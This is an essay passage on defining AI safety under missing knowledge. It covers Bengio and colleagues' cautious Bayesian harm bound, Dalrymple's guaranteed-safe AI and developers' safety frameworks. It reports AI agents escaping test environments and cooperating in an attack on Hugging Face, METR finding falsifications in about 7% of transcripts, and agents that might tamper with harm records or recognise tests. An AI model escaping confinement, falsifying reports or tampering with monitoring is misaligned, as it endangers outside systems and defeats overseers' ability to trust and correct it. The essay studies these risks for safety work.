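OpenAI could have reduced some of its uncertainty beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that, by the company's account, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, suggests that outside specialists had not expected the attack either.

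The cooperation also shows why a failure rate for single agents can mislead. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack (again invented). The chance of any attack is about 11% whether or not the agents cooperate, but the expected number of attackers is 0.12 if they act separately and about 136 if one agent's plan spreads to all the others. The designer of an aircraft with two pumps similarly has to worry about a single cause that makes both fail.

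Testing an agent that has some route to real systems can injure people, unlike testing a tumour classifier on stored scans, so the search for evidence may itself add risk. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not check the report's claims. If this claim is right, the test was less well protected than the products. OpenAI's plans include tighter confinement with several layers of defence, and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

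### A bound from cautious theories

Two research proposals would account for missing knowledge in the condition that an AI system must meet before it acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories that all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the chance of harm can give a figure that is too low if the right theory is in a minority with high estimates. Using the highest estimate avoids this problem, because it can never be below the right theory's estimate.

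Since anyone can invent a frightening theory, the method ignores those that the evidence has made very improbable. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and four theories remain:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 1% |
| 3 | 9% | 5% |
| 4 | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probabilities, is 1.3%. To apply the cautious rule, the developer chooses a number $\alpha$ and goes down the list from the most probable theory. A theory stays if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the first three theories stay, and the highest estimated chance of harm among them is also 5%. If the limit for acting is 2%, the developer would allow the action based on the average but block it under the cautious rule.

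Bengio and colleagues prove that

$$P(H=1\mid x,D,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in M_\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,D,\tau).$$

Here $H=1$ means that harm occurs, $x$ is the situation with the proposed action, $D$ is the data so far, $M_\alpha$ is the set of theories still under consideration, and $\tau^*$ is the true theory. The inequality holds at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory.

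The proof does not require independent observations, so it can apply to an agent whose own actions affect what it sees next. Another version, for independent observations, uses the theory with the highest product of probability and chance of harm, which is theory 4 in the table. This version is guaranteed to work only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

The condition on $\alpha$ is strict. If the four theories started out equally likely, a developer who wants 95% confidence needs $\alpha$ below 1.25%. With $\alpha$ at 1.2%, theory 4 drops out and the bound is 5%. But if the four theories are what remain of 1,000 equally likely ones, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005%. Theory 4 then stays, the bound becomes 50%, and the agent may be able to do very little.

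A small experiment ran into the same difficulty. A program chose among ten options in a game with 1,024 possible theories, and too high a reward caused an explosion. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the rule blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was close to 1, because the rule seldom blocked anything. At values in between, the rule did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Since each theory started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. The experiment gives little evidence that a developer can have both the guarantee and a useful agent.

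The true theory must also be among those considered. A theory in which isolated agents cannot communicate would not have helped in July 2026, however cautiously anyone used it. The paper suggests that partial theories, such as the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might relax this requirement, but leaves that as an open problem. It also leaves open how to calculate the probabilities for realistic systems and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the program that estimates its risk.

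Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the recording works. An agent that interferes with the record could make the wrong theory look better. This is a practical concern, since METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating interference as a harm in itself, so that the agent avoids interfering even once.

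A limit on the risk of each action also lets the total risk grow with the number of actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 63%. Because $H$ can only be yes or no, the same limit applies to a deleted file and a person's death unless the developer sets a separate limit for each level of severity.

Even so, the method fits the general definition better than an average does. The gap between 1.3% and 5% exists because nobody knows which theory is right, and data that ruled out theory 3 would shrink it. A Bayesian who accepts averages would call the rule overcautious, since the average already weights theory 3 by its probability. That objection is convincing if the probabilities are good, but for a new kind of agent they may be little more than the developer's first guess.

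### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, and describe three parts that could produce one. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

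An invented example is a pump that gives a drug every six hours. In the world model, half of the drug in the body disappears between doses. The specification is that the body never contains more than 10 units. If no dose exceeds 5 units, the amount in the body can never exceed 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. This proves that the pump is safe for every possible sequence of such doses, which testing could not do.

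If a patient has failing kidneys and only a quarter of the drug disappears between doses, repeated doses of 5 units would build up towards 20. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about how quickly the drug disappears is false for this patient. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A designer who assumed the slower rate for everyone would limit each dose to 2.5 units, which might be too little for a patient with healthy kidneys.

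They cite bridges as evidence that theory can achieve what testing cannot. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better. Better steel and inspection probably helped too. Bridge designers also had a much easier world to model, because they had to account for forces such as wind, not for an adversary searching for weak joints.

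For a software agent, the world model would have to include other programs, their undiscovered faults and the people who use them. It is hard to see how anyone could know that such a model was complete. As with the "unsinkable" ship, the chance that the model is flawed could be far greater than the risk calculated from it.

The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves argue that formal goals tend to differ from what people meant. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, which would at least make the uncertainty explicit. They also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimated limit that approaches the right value as computing power grows.

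Bengio, who also worked on the proposal, and his colleagues call it an open question whether anyone can realise the programme. The question remains open for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* stated in February 2026 that computer scientists could not yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed specification and verification as research topics. The approach looks more promising for narrow systems like the pump, where engineers can describe most of the relevant world and check the description.

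### Missing evidence in developers' frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report* defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, much like the EU AI Act. It calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Neither definition includes uncertainty from missing knowledge. The definition of safety also leaves out severity, so taken literally, it makes a system with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe safer than one with a larger chance of causing a mild injury.

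Outside its glossary, the report discusses missing knowledge in detail. It warns that failing to find risks does not show that they are low, because testers often miss faults, especially when their access or resources are limited. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, but may act only after people have been harmed if they wait for proof.

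In 2025, twelve developers published or updated safety frameworks that set out their own approaches. Several of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, under which the company will add certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. The company then doesn't have to estimate how often people will misuse the model. Capability is easier to test than harm, but it can be as imperfect a guide to harm as tonnage was to the number of lifeboats the *Titanic* needed.

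In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that acted only on its best estimate of the risk might have decided that the safeguards were unnecessary. These companies took a precaution against epistemic uncertainty, even though the frameworks' definitions of risk may barely mention it.

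Some companies instead judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But each release raises the baseline for the next. If each of 20 releases raises the chance of some disaster by 5% over the previous level, the chance ends up 2.65 times as high, although each increase looked small. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 framework used a steadier baseline by comparing models with search engines and textbooks.

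Whichever baseline a company uses, it largely judges for itself how much risk to accept. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that there is no established way to validate such a decision before release. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince the FAA that its data are good enough. An AI developer that can accept its own weak evidence has less reason to collect more, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

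### Is AI safety simply the prevention of harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They defend this definition against two narrower views, one that limits the field mainly to catastrophes and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering.

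The first of these views sets the general definition's severity threshold extremely high, so biased lending and leaks of private data would fall below it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to include such harms, partly because they expect this to bring more of the relevant experts into policy discussions and so reduce harm. That is a prediction about how governments and funders will respond, and it could prove wrong if widening the field drew attention away from rare disasters.

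Engineers face similar pressure to widen their idea of harm. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) write that system safety has focused for decades on physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers increasingly consider this focus too narrow for AI, which can also reinforce systemic harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the engineering view because it would exclude useful non-engineering work, such as philosophical arguments about whether advanced AI would seek power. Möller's definition comes from engineering but avoids this objection because it sets a goal and does not prescribe a method. A sound argument about how a future system could cause harm reduces epistemic uncertainty, even if nobody builds or tests anything.

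Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account has no separate place for uncertainty. They include research on how current systems behave because preventing harm requires understanding it. But their account sorts research projects, which is not enough for a developer who has to compare two systems.

Suppose two agents each cause harm in an estimated 1 in 10,000 tasks. The first agent's estimate comes from ten million closely observed tasks, and the second's from a week of tests that the agent may have recognised as tests. Definitions based on harm or risk alone do not distinguish the agents, because research on each aims to prevent harm and their estimated risk is the same, as it was for machines A and B. Only a definition that includes missing knowledge counts the second agent as less safe, which gives its developer a reason to restrict what it can do until better evidence is available.
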